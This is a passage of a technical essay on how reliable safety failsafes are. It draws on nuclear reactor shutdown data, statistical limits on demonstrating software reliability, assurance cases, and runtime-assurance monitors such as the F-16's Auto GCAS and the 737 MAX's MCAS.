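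The two breakers did not fail independently. The NRC found wear, dirt and a lack of lubrication in the latches. It considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause and listed corrosion from improper lubrication among the other possible causes. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, although their maker, Westinghouse, had recommended it in 1974. Staff had serviced the latches on both breakers in January 1983, but had not followed Westinghouse's latest advice. A constant failure rate λ does not describe such parts well, because a latch becomes more likely to stick as it wears.

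NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists earlier breaker failures at Salem and four other plants. Each involved only one of the two breakers, so none prevented an automatic shutdown. Redundancy therefore seemed to work, even though both channels had the same weakness. Tests that NRC ordered at other plants after the Salem incident found more faults, including some in breakers from another manufacturer. NRC reported that four breakers at San Onofre in California failed to open in tests in March 1983.

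The mechanism that failed at Salem was a fail-safe design. A powered coil held the latch, and cutting the power was meant to release it. This protects against a broken wire but not a sticky latch. The manual switch also sent current to a second coil, which forced the breakers open and allowed the reactor to shut down, though it would not have worked in a power cut. According to the NRC, engineers later connected the automatic signal to the second coil as well.

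The regulator's staff also proposed a completely separate shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting recorded by NRC, W. Kerr asked how this would address a problem that the staff had attributed to poor maintenance and management. A second system of a different design would be unlikely to fail at about the same time for the same reason, although a plant that neglects one system may well neglect the other.

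### Estimates from American reactors

Idaho National Laboratory later estimated the reliability of these shutdown systems in NUREG/CR-5500, a series of studies for the regulator. The lab's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* covers the years 1984 to 1995. Engineers reviewed about 15,000 event reports, picked out the relevant failures, and classified each as independent or shared. They used shutdown records and test schedules to estimate how many times each component had been called on to work, then calculated its probability of failure. They combined these probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram of all the modelled combinations of component failures that would stop the whole system from working.

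For one common Westinghouse design, the result was a failure probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, or about 1 failure in 45,000 demands, if no operator steps in. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of that probability. The *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, the *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and the *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* summarise companion studies, which gave lower figures for those makers' systems.

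| Maker | Years of data | Failures per million demands | Share from common causes | With a manual shutdown as backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (one design) | 1984–1995 | 22 | about 95% | 5.5 |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | nearly 100% | 2.6 |
| Combustion Engineering (four designs) | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | about 99% | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Babcock & Wilcox (two designs) | 1984–1998 | 0.78 and 1.6 | over 99% | 0.009 and 0.84 |

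These figures are model estimates based on component data, not counts of failures over a million actual demands. The uncertainty range for the Westinghouse figure is 5.8 to 57 failures per million demands. The figures for the other three makers are better than level 4, which Lundteigen described as the limit of what engineers believe they can achieve.

The estimates also depend on which years they cover. The regulator's direct count for Westinghouse reactors up to 1995 is one failure in 10,182 demands, a rate more than four times as high as the model's estimate. That single failure was at Salem. The count seems to treat the two Salem events as one, and counting both would double the observed rate. The Westinghouse study starts in 1984, the year after Salem. A record that begins just after a serious failure will tend to look better than the long run, although there is a good reason to leave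 Salem out, since the industry then changed both the breakers and their maintenance. The General Electric study likewise starts four years after 76 of 185 control rods failed to go in fully at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The finding about common causes is more robust than the totals because it appears in all four studies. In the General Electric model, combinations of independent failures contribute less than 0.1% of the risk. An engineer who assumed that all failures were independent would have judged the system about a thousand times safer than the study found.

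Idaho National Laboratory attributes 80% of the common-cause events across all makers to normal wear or to parts drifting out of specification, 7% to design and manufacture, and 6% to human error. Parts of the same age that do the same work tend to wear out together. Hauge and colleagues assume that natural wear produces only independent failures, which fits these data poorly.

In most of these events, several parts were degraded but still working, so a test had some chance of catching the problem in time. At General Electric reactors in 1984, unsuitable material in the valve seats affected all the main valves that trigger the rods. Operators had to test a tenth of the rods every four months, and Idaho National Laboratory believes this rule helped expose such problems before they became catastrophic.

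Maintenance also caused shared faults. In 1989, maintenance work on a Westinghouse reactor disabled both electronic cards that passed the shutdown signal to the breakers, one in each channel. Staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power. Simultaneous failure of these two cards still accounted for 46% of the estimated risk in the design with 22 failures per million.

Real emergencies revealed hardly any of the component failures. They exposed two at Combustion Engineering plants and none at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Most of the rest were found by tests and by people walking round the plant. An autonomous machine can still be tested, but people can inspect it in this way only if someone visits regularly.

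The last column of the table shows a fourfold gain from operators at Westinghouse reactors, which Idaho National Laboratory attributes mainly to the manual signal bypassing the two cards. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a separate electrical path, which a designer could also give to an automatic system. At General Electric reactors, where the manual signal has to pass through the same relays and valves as the automatic one, the gain is only about twofold.

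### Digital systems and missing data

Most of this evidence concerns relays, breakers and valves, whereas a new autonomous system will depend largely on software. A software fault is present from the day someone writes the code, in every channel that runs it, rather than arising at random between tests. A proof test that passes once will keep passing unless the test changes. Neither the failure rate λ nor a yearly test interval T describes such a fault well.

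In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) examined 1,580 industry reports of safety-significant events at American plants from 2016 to 2023. They found 43 that involved digital control equipment, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. Their share of all reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. The rise could reflect wider use of digital equipment, fewer events of other kinds, or worse reliability, and the counts alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

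A broader industry database yielded 636 possible digital failures between 1997 and 2023. The records did not identify a cause for 88% of the hardware failures and 61% of the software failures. Without a cause, an analyst can't tell whether the same fault was also present in another channel.

The records also lacked consistent information on the number of devices in use, their operating hours, and how often they were called on to act. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by operating hours or demands, and Liu and colleagues had only the number of failures. They concluded that the data are not yet sufficient to routinely estimate the reliability of digital components. They also warned against forcing digital failures into the common-cause models used for hardware. One faulty processor or network can disable several different functions at once, which a beta factor for identical channels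 does not cover.

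## How much reliability can be shown in advance

A new failsafe has no service record, so its maker needs other grounds for claiming that it will fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The maker can create demands on purpose and count the failures, which is enough to support modest claims. For the strictest claims, testing would take longer than any project lasts, so the maker also has to argue that the design contains no faults.

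### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a failsafe works in all of n tests. If it had a probability p of failing each test, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Showing that a failsafe fails no more than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A worse failsafe would pass them all less than one time in 20.

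| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 100,000 demands | 300,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the maker then repairs the fault, the earlier tests were of an older design, so strictly the count starts again.

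The tests also have to resemble real demands. Thirty thousand emergency stops on a dry warehouse floor are poor evidence about stopping on a wet loading ramp. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into one for another.

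A computer can quickly run 30,000 tests of a program, whereas that many tests would wear out a large valve. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. If the program instead received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the first failure would come after about 16 days of testing. They considered the second figure optimistic, because programs with rare inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check every answer. Still, testing can show the reliability of a failsafe that acts once a year much more easily than that of a program that flies an aircraft continuously.

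Computers have become far faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that simulation now makes very extensive testing feasible. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the "oracle", the program or person that judges whether each result is correct. If the oracle uses the same wrong definition of a safe stop as the failsafe, the tests will not reveal the error, however many are run.

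### Why the strictest claims are out of reach

The civil aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not find this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show in advance that complex software met the target.

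Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion, having seen a system run for t hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without one. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies of their flight-control system would take 114 years to produce a single failure, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

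Developers normally fix the faults they find, so the final version should fail less often than earlier versions did in testing. Engineers use this improvement to predict the reliability of the repaired program. But the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take increasingly long to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

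A development method's past success gives only limited assurance about the next system. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its projects, and we start with no opinion about the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

Some engineers took these arguments to mean that nobody can demonstrate a PFD below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called a single limit for all systems absurd, since a protection program of a few lines is very different from an air traffic control network. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The designers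 of IEC 61508 took a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Separate programs that fail together

Letting three programs vote can make a system more reliable, but testing each program separately does not show how reliable the system is, because that also depends on whether their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli calculated the result for three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs, a rate low enough to be useful but high enough to test feasibly. The system fails if at least two programs are wrong together. If their errors are independent, this happens about once in 93 million hours. Without that assumption, the system's chance of failing in a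 given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in a well-known experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

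Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Butler and Finelli report that the statistical analysis rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The programmers were students, most with only a few months of paid experience, and all wrote in the same language. Professional teams with different tools might share fewer mistakes. The experiment also counted a program as wrong if any of 241 results differed from the reference, although only one of them was the decision to launch. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately. Other experiments confirmed the main result.

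Programs can fail on the same demands even if their programmers did not copy each other, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail together on 1 in a million, but in fact they do so on 1 in 10,000. The second program still makes the system ten times safer, but the owner cannot work out that benefit from the two individual failure rates, just as an engineer cannot work out the beta factor for a pair of valves from the failure rate of one.

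Industry experience is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Airbus aircraft have flown a very large number of hours with different programs for the same flight-control functions, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that used this diversity. But this evidence came only after years of service.

Cost used to discourage N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. But programs from one model, or from models trained on much the same code, may well fail on the same hard cases, so they can't be assumed to be independent.

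### Adding an argument to the tests

A program that contains no fault that matters will never fail, however many demands it meets. This gives a developer another way to justify confidence: show by analysis, proof and review that the program probably has no such fault. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, combines the two kinds of evidence in one equation:

PFD = chance that the system has a fault × chance that a faulty system fails on a demand

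He suggests that early nuclear regulators in effect set the first number, the probability that the system has a fault, to 1, and relied on extensive testing to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had instead accepted a 90% chance that the system had no faults, testing would only have had to show that a faulty system fails less than 1 time in 100. By the 3/n rule, that reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from 3,000 to 300.

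Under this equation, a system is also more likely to survive a long life than its PFD alone would imply. If a system has a 90% chance of having no faults, and a faulty system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand, the PFD is 1 in 10,000. If every system had that same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing independently on each demand, only 37% would survive 10,000 demands. Here about 90% survive, because nine systems in ten have no faults, and more demands cannot push the figure below 90%. This is the best reply to the claim that every failsafe eventually fails, although it covers only design faults and not physical failures such as seized valves or flat batteries.

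Most owners would want better odds than 90%, and Rushby shows how early service can improve them. To certify an aircraft, regulators need confidence only in a small fleet's first few months of flying, and they can use that record to justify the next period. If the initial confidence is above 90%, the statistical results he cites allow each stage to bring the total to nearly ten times the number of flights completed so far without failure. A thousand such test flights could support a total of about 10,000, and those could support about 100,000. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when he wrote. An owner could introduce an autonomous machine this way, but only if somebody records every demand on the failsafe and stops the expansion if the failsafe ever fails. The public also carries more of the risk in the early stages, when the evidence is weakest.

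The weak point is the 90%, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had not collected the data to check such judgements. For example, nobody was counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### The backup that may be perfect

It is easier to believe that a program has no faults if it is very small. Littlewood and Rushby used this to justify multiplying probabilities, which is not valid for ordinary pairs of programs. Their model has a complex channel A, which certainly contains faults but rarely fails, and a channel B simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning it may never fail critically however long it runs. Either channel can bring the system to its safe state.

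The system fails only if A fails on a demand, B is imperfect, and B also fails on that demand. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then:

PFD of the system ≤ (chance that A fails on a demand) × (chance that B is imperfect)

The two numbers can be multiplied because the second is the chance that B is imperfect, not the chance that B fails on a particular demand. A hard demand can make two faulty programs fail together, but it cannot introduce a fault into B, which was either perfect or imperfect when it was built. So, for someone who knows both numbers, learning that A has just failed does not change the chance that B is imperfect.

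The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a PFD no worse than 1 in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. If an assessor were 99% sure that the simple system had no design faults, the pair would have a PFD of at most 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini give the target for the plant's protection system as 1 in 10 million, which this approach could meet only if the assessor were 99.99% sure.

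The result leaves out hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately. More seriously, no assessor knows the two numbers, and doubts about one tend to go with doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the hazard analysis was good or bad. If it was good, A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If it was bad, both numbers are ten times higher. Multiplying the averages gives a PFD of 3 in 100,000, but the correct average is 5 in 100,000. The original paper offers a cautious way to allow for such dependence. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", which also covers a channel with a tiny chance of failing.

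### What an assurance case must rule out

An assurance case is a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe. Rushby says it must justify four claims: that the requirements express what the customer really wants, that the assumptions about the world are true, that the specification meets the requirements, and that the finished system meets the specification. A fault is anything that makes one of these claims false, so the 90% in his equation covers mistaken assumptions about the world as well as programming errors.

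Rushby illustrates weak justification with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, which is the correct time, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck, because she didn't check whether the clock was running. Rushby wants a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their conclusion.

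Reviewers put this into practice by looking for "defeaters", which are reasons why a step in the argument might not hold. Consider the claim that a delivery robot will stop before it hits anyone, with 30,000 clean tests as evidence. The defeaters might include:

- The tested software was not the software on sale.
- The tests included no children, wheelchairs or rain.
- The judge of each test counted a light touch as a success.
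- The robots in the tests had new brakes.

Ruling out each of these requires its own evidence, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view, because authors tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. He also asks how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. If a dangerous robot would have passed the tests nearly as often as a safe one, passing them is very weak evidence that the robot is safe.

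An assurance case is indefeasible if no new evidence would change its conclusion. Rushby concedes that the realistic standard is that people cannot think of any such evidence. Perrow's theory of accidents predicts that they will overlook something in complex, tightly coupled systems. An assurance case is therefore more convincing for a simple failsafe with one job than for the complex machine it protects.

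### Learned components and ageing evidence

Many autonomous machines contain learned components, such as neural networks that recognise pedestrians, which are trained on examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers usually justify confidence in a critical component by explaining how it works in every circumstance, but Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The remaining methods, such as random tests and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, use only inputs and outputs. They judge that these methods give very low confidence, so they recommend putting a well-understood guard around the learned component or adding a different second system. In terms of Rushby's equation, nobody has good grounds for assigning a high probability that a large neural network has no faults, so a claim of reliability has to rest almost entirely on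 tests.

Test evidence about such a component also loses value over time, because the conditions it works in can become different from the test conditions even if the component stays the same. For example, a detector that passed its tests in summer may have to detect people in bulky coats and hoods in winter.

Updates cause a similar problem. Imagine 1,000 robots that each need their failsafe once a week. Together, their failsafes would face 30,000 demands in about 30 weeks, enough to support a PFD of 1 in 10,000 if none failed. If the developer retrains the software every four weeks, each version faces only 4,000 demands, enough to support a PFD of about 1 in 1,300. The earlier record is still some evidence if the versions are alike. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and retraining can change behaviour that the developer never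 meant to change.

Self-driving cars face all these difficulties. Suppose human drivers in some region have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take six years to cover that distance, and their software would change many times during those years.

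Less serious crashes are more common, so they give useful evidence much sooner. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, the comparison would take 3 million miles without an injury crash, or about three weeks of driving for the same fleet. A real fleet will have some injury crashes, so the comparison will take longer. A good result still would not show how the fleet compares with human drivers on deaths, because a car could avoid most minor collisions through quick reactions and yet make a rare mistake at high speed that no human driver would.

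Mileage also measures the whole car, and the failsafe is only one part of it. If the car needs its failsafe once every 10,000 miles, 300 million miles contain 30,000 demands, which is enough to test a claim that the failsafe fails only once in 10,000 demands. But the operator has to log each demand and what the failsafe did. Demands that a safety driver dealt with first do not count, because they don't show whether the failsafe would have worked. At Salem, the operators' quick reactions hid the fact that the shutdown system had failed.

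## Monitors that hand control to a simpler backup

Bloomfield and Rushby recommended a well-understood guard for a learned component that nobody can fully verify. Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They leave the complex controller as it is, check its commands while the machine is running, and keep a simpler controller ready to take over. The case for safety then rests on the guard and the simpler controller, which are small enough to analyse.

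The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast, unproven program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and nothing is missing. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list. The final list is therefore always right, even if the fast program makes mistakes.

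Unlike a list, a moving vehicle can't be set aside while a program checks it, so the monitor has to evaluate each command before the vehicle carries it out.

### One cycle of the monitor

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor, a backup controller and a switch, which engineers insert between the complex controller and the machine. Many times a second, the system goes through four steps:

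1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at this speed".
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying out that command for one short interval.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, it sends the backup's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this as a rule with two cases:

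command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state lies in C  
command sent = backup command, otherwise

Here C is the set of safe states, and the rule works only if the backup can avoid harm from every state in C. A car travelling at 15 m/s and 10 m from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it is outside C because its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

If the machine starts inside C, every command that passes the check keeps it there. When a command fails the check, the machine is still inside C, so the backup can take over successfully. This guarantee holds however badly the advanced controller behaves, so the method suits software that nobody can verify.

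Most designs require engineers to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this verification. The system keeps the last complete escape plan that passed the check and follows it if no new plan passes. The backup can then be a neural network that is sometimes wrong. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft. But the proof depends on accurately predicting where each plan leads.

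The standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, F3269. Under the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, runtime assurance can be used as an alternative to establishing safety at the design stage, including for off-the-shelf software not developed to aerospace standards. The title of the 2017 edition referred only to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included engineers from Boeing and the American aviation regulator, explained the reasons for the revision.

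A monitor may also need to check for dangers further ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly checked for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. It proposes a framework that also checks whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to complete its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A delivery drone, for example, could avoid collisions throughout its outward flight but still end up without enough battery to reach a landing site.

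### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds only if the model of the machine and its surroundings is correct, the sensor readings are accurate, the backup works, and the switch acts in time. A braking vehicle shows what happens when each of these conditions fails.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, and then slows by 6 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

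15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 m

The monitor must trigger the brakes at least 23 m before an obstacle, plus a margin for the distance the vehicle travels between checks. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is:

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 m

A monitor set for dry roads would trigger 19 m too late. The next table gives the vehicle's speed when it reaches the obstacle if the monitor used the dry-road calculation and one of its assumptions was wrong.

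| What is wrong | Condition that fails | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| The road is wet | Correct model | 10.6 m/s |
| The speed sensor reads 10% low | True sensor readings | 6.9 m/s |
| Braking starts after 0.5 s, not 0.3 s | Switching in time | 6.0 m/s |
| The brakes don't work | Working backup | 15 m/s |

Small errors matter because braking removes most of the speed near the end of the stopping distance. A speed reading 10% too low leads to an impact at nearly half the original speed. On the wet road, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 38 km/h even though its brakes work perfectly.

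The designer could set the threshold at 42 m for all weather. On dry roads the vehicle would then brake 19 m earlier than it needs to, often for obstacles that would have moved away or that the advanced controller was about to steer around. A monitor that measured the road's grip could adjust the threshold, but it would then depend on another sensor reading being correct.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

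The best-known successful use of this method keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Pilots can black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tests aircraft, the service had 34 such F-16 accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. Here the "advanced controller" is the pilot, and the monitor can work without identifying why the pilot has stopped flying properly.

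The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's maker, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system uses precise navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to determine whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* identifies this fixed manoeuvre as the backup controller.

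Nuisance activations were a serious design problem because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that took control during a low attack run would soon annoy them, and they can override it. Auto GCAS therefore starts its recovery only at the last instant, when a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so already. Air Force Magazine described an early save in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Acting this late leaves little room for error, since an aircraft diving vertically at 600 knots falls about 31 m in a tenth of a second.

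In development, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. By the 3/n rule, that record would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 560 demands, if the tests resembled real emergencies and the design stayed the same throughout. The Air Force began fitting the system in 2014 and had it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016.

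Lockheed Martin credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave those figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's count may be out of date, since only two more aircraft in over six years would be a marked slowdown.

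These saves are strong evidence that the system works, since most of the pilots would probably have died without it. But we can't calculate a PFD from the saves alone, because we would also need the number of times a fitted system failed to prevent a crash. We also can't get a PFD by comparing accident totals before and after 2014 unless we know how many hours the aircraft flew and how many aircraft had the system.

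### Losses without the system

Some well-documented F-16 losses involved aircraft that did not have Auto GCAS. They still help to show what such a monitor needs.

On a December night in 2020, an F-16C crashed in a forest in Michigan after its pilot became disoriented in cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the aircraft had an older function that only warned the pilot. It was meant to warn when the height above ground fell to the height the aircraft would lose in a 4g pull-up, plus a buffer. That is a sound test of whether recovery is still possible, but the function took the height from a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which can't measure it properly when the aircraft is banked or diving steeply. The attitude that made a warning necessary also kept the F-16 outside the altimeter's working range for the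 whole of its final manoeuvre, so the pilot would have received no warning.

The investigators also calculated how much height a recovery would have needed. At one point the aircraft was at 7,500 feet, descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate pull-up at 7g would have used about 2,000 feet. A pull-up at 4g, which the pilot is estimated to have reached, would have used 3,500 to 4,000 feet. As with the dry and wet roads, a monitor that assumed a 7g pull-up would act far too late for a backup that delivered only 4g.

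Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot. AFRL describes the system as relying on GPS and a terrain database, and this aircraft's GPS had not been tracking any satellites. The pilot had also tried to realign the navigation system in flight. The failure that helped disorient him might therefore also have disabled the monitor.

Huang Yang-te, a former Taiwanese F-16 instructor, made a similar point after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS but not yet fitted it. Huang told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that people should not blame the crash on the missing system, because it gets its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not work if that computer had failed. A monitor that shares a computer with the machine it protects is exposed to a common-cause failure.

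The month before, another Taiwanese F-16V had dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000 after its pilot blacked out. His wingman's radio calls woke him in time.

### What happens after the rescue

Auto GCAS normally returns control to a pilot who has recovered, an advantage that a fully autonomous system would lack. Lockheed Martin describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system began to level the aircraft, and the student woke up and pulled harder on the controls to help.

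Once the backup has taken over, an autonomous machine must either return control to the software that caused the danger or leave the backup in control. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the software may repeat the same command, and control may switch back and forth. If the backup stays in control, the machine needs a safe state where it can remain until someone arrives, and stopping may endanger other people. The F-16's pull-up, for example, keeps the aircraft safe only temporarily, since it still has to land.

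The F-16's hazard is also unusually easy to avoid. The ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and climbing almost always takes the aircraft away from it. A self-driving car on a street full of pedestrians has none of these advantages, so Auto GCAS's record is weak evidence about monitors for such cars.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. In both accidents the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

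Indonesian investigators traced the false reading in the first crash to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. They criticised Boeing for relying on a single sensor and for not fully examining what would happen if MCAS activated several times. They also found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond and had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. In 2020, a US House committee also blamed the single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

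MCAS had no separate advanced controller to check, and nothing tested whether its own commands were safe, so it was not a Simplex system. But it failed in a way that any runtime monitor can. The software signaled the condition it was designed to detect and moved the tail surface as intended, but the condition did not exist. In the terms used earlier, this was a spurious trip in a machine where the response itself was dangerous.

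Boeing had relied on the pilots to correct a false activation. A fully autonomous aircraft with the same design would have lacked even that protection.

Before regulators allowed the grounded aircraft to fly again, Boeing limited MCAS to one activation for each high reading and changed it to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagree. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. Giving up MCAS's protection in that case is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A driverless vehicle can't switch off its only collision monitor and carry on. It would need a third sensor to settle the disagreement, or it would have to slow down or stop.

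### Monitors for learned perception

Runtime assurance looks especially attractive for neural networks because its guarantee does not depend on how the advanced controller works. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied F3269 to learned components. The company argued that a component might still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture would prevent this from affecting safety.

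This argument is strong if the network only chooses commands. Suppose a network steers a robot, and separate sensors measure the robot's position and its distance to the nearest wall. The monitor can then calculate whether the brakes would still stop the robot in time, however strangely the network steers.

The argument is much weaker if the network also handles perception. Suppose a camera network fails to recognise a pedestrian and reports an empty road. A monitor that relies on that report will correctly calculate that the vehicle could stop before the next known obstacle, and will let it drive on because the calculation leaves out the pedestrian.

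A better backup won't help when the monitor misses the danger. If the monitor misses 1 danger in 100 and the backup brakes fail 1 time in 10,000 when triggered, the whole failsafe fails in about 1 danger in 99. With perfect brakes, it would still fail in 1 in 100.

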